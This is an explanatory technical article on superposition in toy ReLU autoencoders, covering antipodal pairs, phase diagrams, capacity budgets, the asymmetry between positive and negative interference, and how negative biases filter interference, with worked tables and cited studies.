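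In comments published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported reproducing these basic results with their own code. An interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets readers train the 20-feature model with or without the ReLU, at activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001.

### What happens with two or more active features

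The loss for one active feature leaves out two effects. Interference from several features adds up, so two positive overlaps that are each too small to overcome a negative bias may overcome it together. Active features can also interfere with one another, and negative interference then adds to the loss. For example, if both features of an antipodal pair have value 1, their contributions cancel and both outputs are 0 instead of 1.

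Sometimes the information is lost altogether, as in the earlier colour example. When only one of three features 120° apart in a plane is active, the ReLU model recovers its value exactly, whatever that value is. But when all three are equally active, the activation vector is zero, just as it is for a blank input. Shi and colleagues note that the error in this case grows without limit as the features' shared value increases.

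The two-active-feature term also breaks some of the ties above. For three equal features in a plane with unit-length directions and zero biases, L_2 is 0.375 for the triangle and 0.333 for the antipodal pair with a separate third feature. The pair therefore has the lower loss when p is small, even though Elhage and colleagues suggest that the triangle is the best arrangement for three equally sparse features. This result depends on the distribution of feature values. If active features always had value 1, L_2 would be 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the pair, so the triangle would have the lower loss.

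McGrath worked out the full loss, including inputs with both features active, for two features in one dimension without biases. When both features were important and not very sparse, he found a minimum at which they point in the same direction with lengths of about 1/√2. The one-active-feature loss does not favor this solution. When the features are equally important, that loss is the same as if the dimension were given to one feature, whereas it would be zero for an antipodal pair.

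Even so, the approximation can be useful when most inputs have several active features. Elhage and colleagues observe that models often arrange features so that each one overlaps with only a few others. With 20 features and p = 0.1, when one feature is active, there is an 86% chance that at least one other is too. But if the feature belongs to an antipodal pair orthogonal to all the others, only its partner can interfere with it, and the partner is active just 10% of the time.

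This argument fails when every feature overlaps with many others and dozens are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active per input, so the probability that an input has at most one active feature is about 10⁻²⁰. They split the loss of the represented features into errors on active features and errors on inactive ones, and treat the combined interference as random noise that affects both.

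## When is an extra feature worth the interference it causes?

An extra feature is worth storing when leaving it out would increase the network's loss more than the interference it causes, in its own readout and those of other features, would. Rare features usually meet this condition because they are seldom active together.

### Two on/off features in one dimension

Suppose that two independent, equally important features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the layer has one dimension. As an antipodal pair, the features have the directions 1 and −1. The activation is h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). There are four possible inputs:

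| Input (x_1, x_2) | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the model gives the same output as it would for a blank input. The average error is 2p².

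The alternative is to give the dimension to feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2. This causes an error of 1 whenever feature 2 is on, or p on average, so sharing has a lower error when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, point out that always outputting feature 2's mean, p, would be a better baseline. The average error from dropping feature 2 then falls to its variance, p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

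But the pair can use a bias too. Give both outputs a bias b between 0 and 1/2, and shorten the directions to a squared length of 1 − b. The model still reads a single active feature exactly, while the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) now both produce the output b for each feature. The best compromise is b = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which gives an average error of

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This is less than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2. The break-even point is therefore 1/3 only if the pair has no bias, and it is 1/2 again if both arrangements use their best biases.

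| p | Drop one, output 0 | Drop one, output its mean | Antipodal pair | Antipodal pair, best bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.152 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For rare features these refinements hardly matter. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold whichever baseline one uses.

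The best linear readout explains half the variance of x_1 at every p. If each feature has variance σ², then h has variance 2σ² and its covariance with x_1 is σ², so the squared correlation between them is σ⁴/(σ² · 2σ²) = 1/2. The ReLU readout without a bias explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 and 89% at p = 0.1. It falls to the linear readout's 50% at p = 1/3.

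### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with two features and one dimension to see how importance, as well as sparsity, affects whether a model drops an extra feature, stores it in superposition or gives it a dedicated dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1 and varied that of the other, the "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the activation probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They call the resulting map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

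Superposition appeared only when the features were sparse enough, and how sparse they had to be depended on their relative importance. In the on/off example, suppose the extra feature has importance I ≤ 1. The pair without a bias has a loss of (1 + I)p², because both outputs are wrong when both features are on. Dropping the extra feature gives a loss of I·p(1 − p). Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + 2I), which is 1/3 for equal importances but only about 0.08 for I = 0.1. The threshold is lower for a less important feature because including it also disturbs the readout of the more important one.

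To explain the sharp boundaries, Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of three fixed candidates: W = (1, 0), which drops the extra feature, W = (0, 1), which drops the other one, and W = (1, −1), the antipodal pair. Each loss changes smoothly with importance and sparsity. But where two of the loss curves cross, the best solution jumps from one candidate to another, and the extra feature's weight can go from 0 to −1 with nothing in between. The lowest possible loss is continuous at the crossing but its slope is not, which makes this a first-order phase change in the language of physics. (Strictly speaking, phase transitions require an infinitely large system. Elhage and colleagues use the term for any discontinuous change.)

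With three features in two dimensions, there is a choice about which features share. The four candidates in this case were:

- dropping the extra feature;
- dropping one of the other two;
- pairing the extra feature with one of the others;
- pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension.

Elhage and colleagues left out the triangle, in which all three features overlap. Their diagrams again showed distinct regions. In the on/off version, putting two features in the same dimension adds p² times their summed importance to the loss, so the two least important features should share. An extra feature that matters more than the others then gets its own dimension at any sparsity, whereas with only one dimension it would have to share once the features were rare enough.

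How often a feature is active can also determine whether the model represents it. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, which the model arranged as a pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it, and eventually the model dropped it and rearranged the other four as two antipodal pairs. Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement in two dimensions, so they trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. The discarded runs showed how the loss of each arrangement continued past the point where another became better.

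### The "confused feature" regime

The fixed candidates for two features omit a solution that McGrath found for dense, important features in a model without biases. In this solution, both features point in the same direction, so the model can no longer tell them apart. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime in his published comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues.

Both outputs are then the average of x_1 and x_2, and the total error averages σ², as it does for a shared direction in the linear model. For equally important on/off features, this error is p(1 − p). Without biases, dropping a feature gives an error of p, so the confused solution is always better than dropping one, and it is better than the plain antipodal pair when p > 1/3. With biases, the model can drop one feature and predict its mean, which also gives an error of p(1 − p), so the confused solution is no longer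 better than dropping a feature. The regime may therefore depend largely on the model having no biases.

McGrath's analysis also shows that in part of the diagram the best weights change smoothly with sparsity rather than abruptly, which explains a blurry area where the three phases meet. The switch between the antipodal and confused solutions, however, appears to be abrupt. Some loss surfaces have two separate minima, and near a transition, training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the worse one. A trained model may therefore drop or confuse a feature even though storing it would have given a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised the confused solution could occur without correlated features.

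### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget that the features compete for. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

where the sum includes j = i. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies, and it is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call its dimensionality. Capacity is 1 for a stored feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for a dropped one, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. Each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2. In a triangle the figure is 2/3, and in a pentagon it is 2/5.

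For uncorrelated features of equal variance, C_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and its linear readout W_i·h, so a linear readout can recover only half the variance of a feature in an antipodal pair, where C_i = 1/2. C_i is a poor guide to what a nonlinear readout can recover, since a ReLU can get 99% of a rare feature's variance from half a dimension. It is still a convenient measure of overlap, and *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses it to compare interference between logical clauses in networks of different widths.

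Scherlis and colleagues assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, and that some weight matrix exists for every way of dividing the capacity budget. Moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another then lowers the loss if the second has a higher marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. At the optimum, all partly represented features therefore have the same marginal benefit. The model drops a feature if its marginal benefit is below this common level even at zero capacity, and gives a feature a dedicated dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level when its capacity reaches 1.

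Sharing a dimension between features depends on diminishing returns to capacity. If returns increase instead, giving one feature the whole dimension is better than giving two features half each, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues switched to a network with quadratic activations that has to compute the single number Σ_i v_i x_i². The coefficient v_i plays the role of importance. They assumed that the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the average loss is

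(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²,

where k is the average of x_i⁴. This is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when much of their variance comes from rare, large values. The two sums correspond to feature benefit and interference.

The threshold is k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. Both sums then have a weight of 2, and the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and the diagonal matrix of the v_i. This is the same low-rank approximation problem as in the linear model, and keeping the m features with the largest coefficients solves it. When k is above 3, misrepresenting a feature costs more relative to overlap, so sharing can pay. Below 3 it never does. The marginal benefit confirms this. With the best vector length for each capacity, it is

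2[(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²,

which falls as C_i grows if k > 3, stays constant if k = 3 and rises if k < 3.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis k in proportion to 1/p. If active values are spread uniformly around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible below p = 0.6. If active values are instead +a or −a with equal probability, k = 1/p and the threshold is p = 1/3. The antipodal pair without a bias has the same break-even point, but the two models are too different for the match to mean much.

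Above the threshold, two features can both be partly represented only if their coefficients differ by less than a factor of (k − 1)/2. Scherlis and colleagues tested the theory on six features in three dimensions, giving five the same coefficient and varying the sixth. By their formulas, the sixth feature always gets its own dimension if its coefficient is at least 2.5 times the others', however sparse the features are. At k = 180, which corresponds to p = 0.01 with uniform values, the model drops it only if its coefficient is less than about 2% of the others'. The phase diagram of the trained networks agreed with the calculated one.

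Scherlis and colleagues also computed capacities for the ReLU autoencoder. The overall pattern was similar to the quadratic model's, with a sharp switch between dropped and dedicated features at mild sparsity and superposition at high sparsity. But while capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 in the quadratic model, it stayed near 1/2 over a large region in the autoencoder, presumably because of antipodal pairs. The idea of shifting small amounts of capacity between features fits the autoencoder less well, because the capacities within each separate group of overlapping features must add up to a whole number. A model made of antipodal pairs can't slightly increase one feature's capacity without breaking up a pair or taking capacity from the other feature in the pair.

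With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This is probably because giving that feature its own dimension would leave only two dimensions for the other five. Those five would then interfere, or one would be missing, which would add loss even when only one feature is active. That loss is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, while the loss from three antipodal pairs is proportional to p².

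### Keeping every feature or sacrificing some

Antipodal pairs can hold at most 2m features. Guo and colleagues studied models far beyond that limit, with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features.

They first show that when features are rare, storing exactly m independent features in dedicated dimensions is never optimal, because the model can always improve by placing one more feature opposite an existing one. How many more it should add depends on the layer's width.

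In narrow models the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. One group had vectors of substantial and nearly equal length, and the other had vectors close to zero. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the layer, the models kept more features, always more than the layer had dimensions, until all 10,000 had vectors of similar length. The trained models reached this full representation by a width of 350, or about 1/29 of a dimension per feature.

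They describe the transition as continuous because the fraction of features kept rises gradually to 1. This is compatible with the abrupt boundaries in the small models, since each feature is either kept or dropped and only the number kept grows gradually. The split between kept and dropped features also suggests that the capacity account needs adjusting here. If returns on capacity diminished from the start, identical features would do best with equal shares, so in a ReLU model the returns probably increase at first.

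Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the interference error from storing it. The error from dropping a feature does not depend on the width m. The interference error of a stored feature grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored features and is inversely proportional to m. An extra feature also adds interference to every feature already stored, so it raises the total interference error by twice its own. The model should therefore stop adding features when the interference error per stored feature reaches half the error from dropping one. For the same reason, storing every feature takes twice the width at which each feature's own interference error would equal the error from dropping it.

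For a large number n of features with an average of E active, the critical width grows as E log(n/E). A classical bound in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has the same form. With the constant that Guo and colleagues derive, the formula gives about 265 for their main experiment, somewhat less than the observed value. The constant is unreliable because it shrinks to zero for on/off features, whereas the width required in the trained models increased when active values varied less. A numerical version of the theory predicts this trend correctly.

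Well below the critical width, most of the remaining error comes from dropped features, so the loss is proportional to E and depends only weakly on m. Well above it, the error comes from interference, and the loss grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m.

When some features are more frequent than others, the rare ones are the last to be represented, and the layer must be wider to represent every feature. The loss is still lower than for equally frequent features with the same average number active, because the frequent features take up more of the space and receive less interference. Guo and colleagues tested only independent features with moderate differences in frequency, and they leave open whether the same transition occurs in other architectures.

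## Why does positive interference cost more than negative interference under ReLU?

With a ReLU, positive interference causes an error whenever the interfering feature is active, while negative interference causes one only when both features are active. If features are rarely active and never negative, the first case is much more common than the second.

The difference arises when a feature is absent and its readout should be zero. A ReLU corrects a readout of −0.3 to zero but leaves one of 0.3 unchanged, so the output looks like a weak detection of the feature.

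### The cost of each sign

Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their directions have length 1, and all biases are zero. If the directions overlap by g, the output for feature 1 is ReLU(x_1 + g·x_2). The table compares g = +c with g = −c, for c between 0 and 1.

| Input (x_1, x_2) | Probability | Output 1, overlap +c | Output 1, overlap −c |
|---|---|---|---|
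| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | c | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 1 + c | 1 − c |

Every wrong output is off by c. With the positive overlap, the last two rows are wrong, and their probabilities add up to p, so the average squared error is pc². With the negative overlap, only the last row is wrong. It has probability p², so the average squared error is p²c². The error from the positive overlap is 1/p times as large, which is 10 times at p = 0.1 and 100 times at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, an overlap of 0.1 produces the same error as an overlap of −1, the most negative value possible. In a linear model, the error would be pc² for both signs.

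If the two features have different activation probabilities, the ratio of loss from positive interference to loss from negative interference in feature 1's readout is 1/p₁, where p₁ is the probability that feature 1 is active. Having negative rather than positive overlaps therefore matters more for rarer features.

The ratio is larger when active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the toy data. A positive overlap then adds pc²/3 to the expected loss, and a negative one adds p²(c²/3 − c³/6). The −c³/6 term appears because an output can't fall below zero, so negative interference never removes more than the feature's own value. The ratio is still close to 1/p for small overlaps, but it rises to 2/p for overlaps of size 1.

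*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, which occurs when one feature is on and the other is off, from simultaneous interference, which occurs when both are on. If each feature is on with probability p, the probability of alternating interference is roughly proportional to p and the probability of simultaneous interference is roughly proportional to p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so making features rarer reduces only the cost of simultaneous interference relative to the benefit. The paper concludes that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a model uses superposition.

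That conclusion assumes that the nonlinearity can suppress alternating interference, but a ReLU with zero bias suppresses only the negative part. If a model adds a feature that overlaps positively with some features it already stores, each overlap causes errors in the readouts of both features. Together, these errors add about 2p times the sum of the squared overlaps to the loss, while leaving the feature out adds about p. With equal importances and the other directions fixed, adding the feature therefore lowers the loss only if the squares of its positive overlaps sum to less than 1/2, however rare the features are.

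### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The next table applies this to whole arrangements, giving the total squared interference that one active feature with value 1 causes in the readouts of all the others. Directions have length 1 and biases are zero.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Overlaps of each feature | Linear readout | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
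| Triangle | 1.5 | −0.5 (twice) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | −0.33 (three times) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 0.5 (twice), −0.5 (twice), −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In a linear model, the antipodal pair has twice the interference of the triangle. With a ReLU, neither has any, and the pair stores more features per dimension. It stores two, the most that any arrangement can store without positive overlaps. Beyond this limit, some errors occur with probability proportional to p, whereas all of an antipodal pair's errors occur with probability proportional to p².

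This helps explain why antipodal pairs are so common in trained models. When Elhage and colleagues experimented with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels.

The parameters that Chen and colleagues calculated for two dimensions and one active feature fit the same explanation. A square, which consists of two antipodal pairs, has directions of length 1 and biases of exactly zero, since there is no positive interference to remove. The pentagon has biases of about −0.28 and directions of length 1.17, and the hexagon has −0.62 and 1.32. The biases can also change how the arrangements rank. For six features at zero bias, the hexagon's total interference is 3, which is worse than the 1.95 of a pentagon with one feature dropped, but with the best biases the hexagon has the lower loss.

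The table explains the triangles less well, because an antipodal pair plus a feature with its own dimension does just as well when one feature is active. The choice between the two arrangements depends on inputs with several active features.

Prieto and colleagues observed the switch to antipodal pairs in a small experiment. They generated 12 features whose correlations follow a circle and trained autoencoders of different widths, with and without a ReLU. The linear models always projected the features onto their top principal components. The ReLU models learned the same circular arrangement with fewer than six dimensions, but formed antipodal pairs with six to ten. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold 12 features in such pairs.

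*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Elimadi trained ReLU autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of normal inputs and inputs altered to increase the loss, then rescaled the feature directions to length 1 and added up each feature's overlaps with all the others. The retained features had totals near −1, which Elimadi interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs, while the dropped features had higher totals. But any set of unit vectors that add up to zero gives a total of −1 for each member, including the triangle and the pentagon, whose positive overlaps partly cancel the negative ones. The totals therefore can't show whether the retained features avoid positive interference.

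### What negative interference still costs

Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active, but it can cause large errors when two are active. In an antipodal pair, the output is the difference between the two values for the larger feature and zero for the smaller one. Both outputs are too low by the value of the smaller feature.

The triangle has smaller overlaps, so its errors are milder. Its three linear readouts are x_1 − (x_2 + x_3)/2 and the corresponding expressions for the other two features.

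| Input | Linear readouts | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

Two equally active features halve each other's readout. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the output.

In the second and third rows, a different decoder could still recover the correct values from the activation vector by subtracting the lowest of the three readouts from each one and multiplying the results by 2/3. For the input (1, 0.4, 0), this gives 1, 0.4 and 0. The method works for any input with at least one absent feature, so the errors in these rows come from the simple ReLU readout.

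In the last row the three directions cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues note that if a layer has one dimension fewer than there are features, and the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best direction to leave out is (1, 1, …, 1). This direction corresponds to all features being active together, which is rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently with probability p, a triangle of three features loses information only when all three are active, with probability p³, while an antipodal pair loses information with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in a million for the triangle and one in ten thousand for the pair.

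The triangle's average total squared error follows from the table. For independent on/off features, exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average is 1.5p²(1 + p). Without the ReLU, it would be 1.5p(1 + p), which is again exactly 1/p times as large.

Removing negative readouts can also cause a problem in later layers. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) considers interference that is normally distributed around zero, as it might be if many small overlaps contribute to each readout. When a later layer adds up many linear readouts, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a ReLU only positive errors remain, so they add up to what the paper calls a drift. If the interference has standard deviation s, the average output for an absent feature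 is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

For example, suppose a later layer adds up the readouts of 100 absent features, each with independent interference of standard deviation 0.1. The sum of the linear readouts averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, while the sum of the ReLU outputs averages about 4. A bias in the later layer could subtract this average if it were constant, but it usually grows with the number of active features because the interference does.

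### When the asymmetry disappears

The ratio of 1/p assumes that the features are independent. A positive overlap causes an error in feature i's readout whenever feature j is active, while a negative overlap causes one only when both features are active. For on/off features, the ratio is therefore one over the probability that i is active given that j is. It is largest for features that are never active together, because negative interference between them never causes an error. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives n-grams, specific short sequences of words or word fragments, as an extreme example of such mutually exclusive features and describes them as well suited to superposition. If two features are always active together, negative interference causes errors as often as positive interference does.

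Elhage and colleagues tested both extremes with two pairs of features in two dimensions. When only one feature in a pair could be active at a time, the models placed the two in opposite directions. When the features in a pair were always active together, the models placed them at right angles. Larger models, with two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, also made the directions within each set nearly orthogonal, so the overlaps were mainly between sets.

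When the models had to fit three pairs of co-occurring features into two dimensions, they no longer had room to put the features in each pair at right angles. They placed them side by side instead, 60° apart in a hexagon. The usual preference for negative interference had reversed, because positive interference can help to reconstruct features that occur together.

The asymmetry also requires features that are never negative and an activation function that treats positive and negative readouts differently. If an active feature can be either +1 or −1, a negative overlap produces a positive readout whenever the interfering feature is −1. A single ReLU output can't return negative values, so recovering such a feature takes two outputs, one reading along W_i and the other along −W_i. When feature i is absent, interference of size c raises one output and lowers the other, and the ReLU removes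 only the lowered one. The loss for rare features is then about pc² for either sign of the overlap, as in a linear model.

A signed feature can be thought of as an antipodal pair of features, its positive and negative parts, which are never active together. If m signed features each have their own dimension, their parts already use both ends of every axis. These 2m directions are the most that m dimensions can hold without any two overlapping positively.

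Superposition can be worthwhile even without the asymmetry. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues shares dimensions between sparse features, although its loss depends only on the squares of the overlaps, so their sign makes no difference. The loss therefore doesn't favor antipodal pairs, which may be part of why the model's features tend to form one large block.

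## How do negative biases filter out interference, and what do they cost?

With a negative bias, the ReLU outputs zero for a feature unless the feature's readout exceeds the size of the bias, which removes weak positive interference. The bias also removes weak signals, and stronger ones come out too low unless the network lengthens its feature directions.

The output for feature i is ReLU(W_i·h + b_i). If b_i = −t, the output is zero for every readout up to t, and W_i·h − t for every readout above it. The ReLU therefore subtracts t from the readouts that pass as well as blocking the ones that don't. (Some other activation functions block weak readouts without shrinking the rest.)

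For sparse, weakly correlated features, Prieto and colleagues give two conditions for good filtering. The average of ReLU(interference + b_i) should be close to zero, and ‖W_i‖² should stay close to 1 to preserve the signal. Small overlaps need only a small bias, so both conditions are easy to meet. In the pentagon, the overlaps are larger and the two conditions conflict.

### The pentagon with a bias

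Neighbouring features in the pentagon have an overlap of 0.309 if their directions have length 1. When feature 1 is active with value 1, a bias of −0.309 reduces the readouts of its two neighbours to zero, but it also reduces the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.691. If feature 1 has a value of 0.5, its output is 0.191, and any value below 0.309 becomes zero.

Longer directions can make up for part of this loss. Let s be the squared length ‖W_i‖². A feature with value 1 then has a readout of s, and each neighbour has a readout of 0.309s. Reading the active feature correctly and silencing its neighbours requires

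s + b = 1 and 0.309s + b = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691s = 1, so s is about 1.447 and b is about −0.447. An active feature with value x now has the output 1.447x − 0.447, or zero if that is negative. A value of 1 still gives 1, but 0.5 gives about 0.28, and values below 0.309 still give 0. Lengthening the directions can't recover these values, because it scales the signal and the interference equally.

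More generally, let θ = |b_i|/‖W_i‖² be the feature value below which the output is zero. The condition ‖W_i‖² + b_i = 1 then becomes ‖W_i‖² = 1/(1 − θ). Elhage and colleagues give a similar relation for their trained pentagons, ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i). For a bias of −0.447, this gives a length of 0.691, but W_i should get longer to compensate for the negative bias. The relation is correct if ‖W_i‖ is replaced by ‖W_i‖² and b_i by the cutoff θ.

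The next table compares four versions of the pentagon. The last column is the average squared error over all five outputs when one feature is active, with its value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Squared length | Bias | Output for value 1 | Output for value 0.5 | Cutoff θ | Neighbour's output for value 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.076 |
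| 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.276 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.403 | 0.206 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

Adding the bias without changing the lengths increases the average error. Adjusting both the bias and the lengths cuts the error in half. The optimal parameters that Chen and colleagues calculated (last row) cut it in half again.

The optimal pentagon lets some interference through. The active feature's neighbours respond when its value is above about 0.67. This is worthwhile because raising the bias slightly above the point of complete suppression adds almost no error from false outputs, while it immediately makes the outputs for most active values more accurate. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the error from an overlap g is proportional to (g + b)³, so it grows extremely slowly as g + b rises from zero.

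The bias can make errors worse when two features are active together. In the third version, suppose features 1 and 3, whose directions are 144° apart, both have value 1. Each has a readout of 0.276, which the bias reduces to zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives positive interference from both, so it has the only nonzero output, 0.447.

### Where to put the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false detections but more missed signals. In larger layers, interference behaves more like random noise. Suppose this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, and each feature is active 1% of the time with a value between 0 and 1.

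A threshold of 0.2 misses about 20% of active features and lets through 2.3% of the readouts of absent ones. Because absent features are 99 times as common as active ones, about three-quarters of the nonzero outputs are false. Raising the threshold to 0.3 reduces the false share to about one in six, but the network then misses 30% of active features. If features were active 10% of the time and the noise stayed the same, about one in five nonzero outputs would be false at the 0.2 threshold.

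For features that are either 0 or 1, with normal noise of standard deviation σ, there is a simple formula for the effect of the activation probability. A readout is more likely to come from an active feature than from an absent one if it exceeds

1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

With σ fixed at 0.2, the best threshold is about 0.59 for p = 0.1 and 0.68 for p = 0.01, because a rarer feature needs stronger evidence. But the noise comes from other features, so if all features become rarer together, its variance falls roughly in proportion to p. The logarithm grows more slowly than p falls, so the threshold tends to go down.

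How well a bias works also depends on the distribution of feature values. If active features always have value 1 and only one is active at a time, the pentagon with a bias of −0.447 makes no errors. If values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, any threshold loses some of them, and a bias closer to zero is better. If values have no upper limit, as with an exponential distribution, no fixed bias can remove all the interference. In the third pentagon, for example, an active feature with value 2 gives each neighbour an output of 0.447.

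When features are correlated and some of the interference is helpful, the bias may have less interference to suppress. According to Prieto and colleagues, it only has to suppress the harmful part, such as false positives on absent features.

A dropped feature needs a positive bias instead. If its bias is negative, its output is always zero, and the size of the bias doesn't affect the loss. Chen and colleagues analysed a pentagon with a sixth feature left out, where setting that feature's bias to the feature's mean, 1/12, lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618. Some of their training runs first reached a pentagon with a negative sixth bias and later moved to the lower-loss version with a positive one.

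### How the starting bias changes the solution

A network's initial biases can affect which solution training finds. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) demonstrated this with a network trained to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. A fixed random matrix compressed the features, so training could improve the readout but couldn't rearrange the features' directions. The network had a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, each with its own bias, followed by a linear output layer without biases. In the main experiments, each feature was active with probability 1/64, so about eight were active per input.

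Jermyn and colleagues wanted more monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature and are easier to interpret than polysemantic ones. They presented each feature on its own and generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

When the biases started near zero, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different solutions. Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive ones.

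Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias near −1. At first, a typical input to a neuron was only about √p, or 0.125, so no neuron was active, and the network couldn't learn because all its gradients were zero. To get training started, they applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them towards zero until some neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss.

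With this procedure, the networks found highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with a loss comparable to before. The exact starting bias mattered little as long as it was below about −√p. In that range, 30–50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature, since there were twice as many neurons as features. This share fell quickly for starting biases closer to zero.

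Penalising the neurons' activations, a more standard way to encourage sparse responses, gave at best a similar number of monosemantic neurons and a slightly higher loss. The bias method did have limits:

- With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than those with biases starting near zero.
- Monosemantic neurons became less common once p rose above about 1/32, and almost none remained when an average of 128 features were active.
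- When the task was to compute absolute values, a negative starting bias was not enough by itself. The network also needed a higher learning rate or slower weight decay.

In the trained networks, the output for a feature with one monosemantic neuron stayed near zero until the feature's value reached about 0.4, then rose but remained below the true value. Jermyn and colleagues explain that an apparent signal may always be interference, so the best estimate of the feature's value is a little lower than the apparent value. When they reduced p to 1/256 for all features, the cutoff fell to about 0.3 and the outputs for strong values were closer to the truth, as expected with less interference. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports similarly attenuated outputs in a network that computes with its features.

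Features with two monosemantic neurons had less shrinkage. A single ReLU gives an output line with one bend, but two can produce a flat section, a steep rise and then a section that follows the true value closely. In the pentagon with directions of length 1, for example, a readout r could pass through

4.4 ReLU(r − 0.309) − 3.4 ReLU(r − 0.4).

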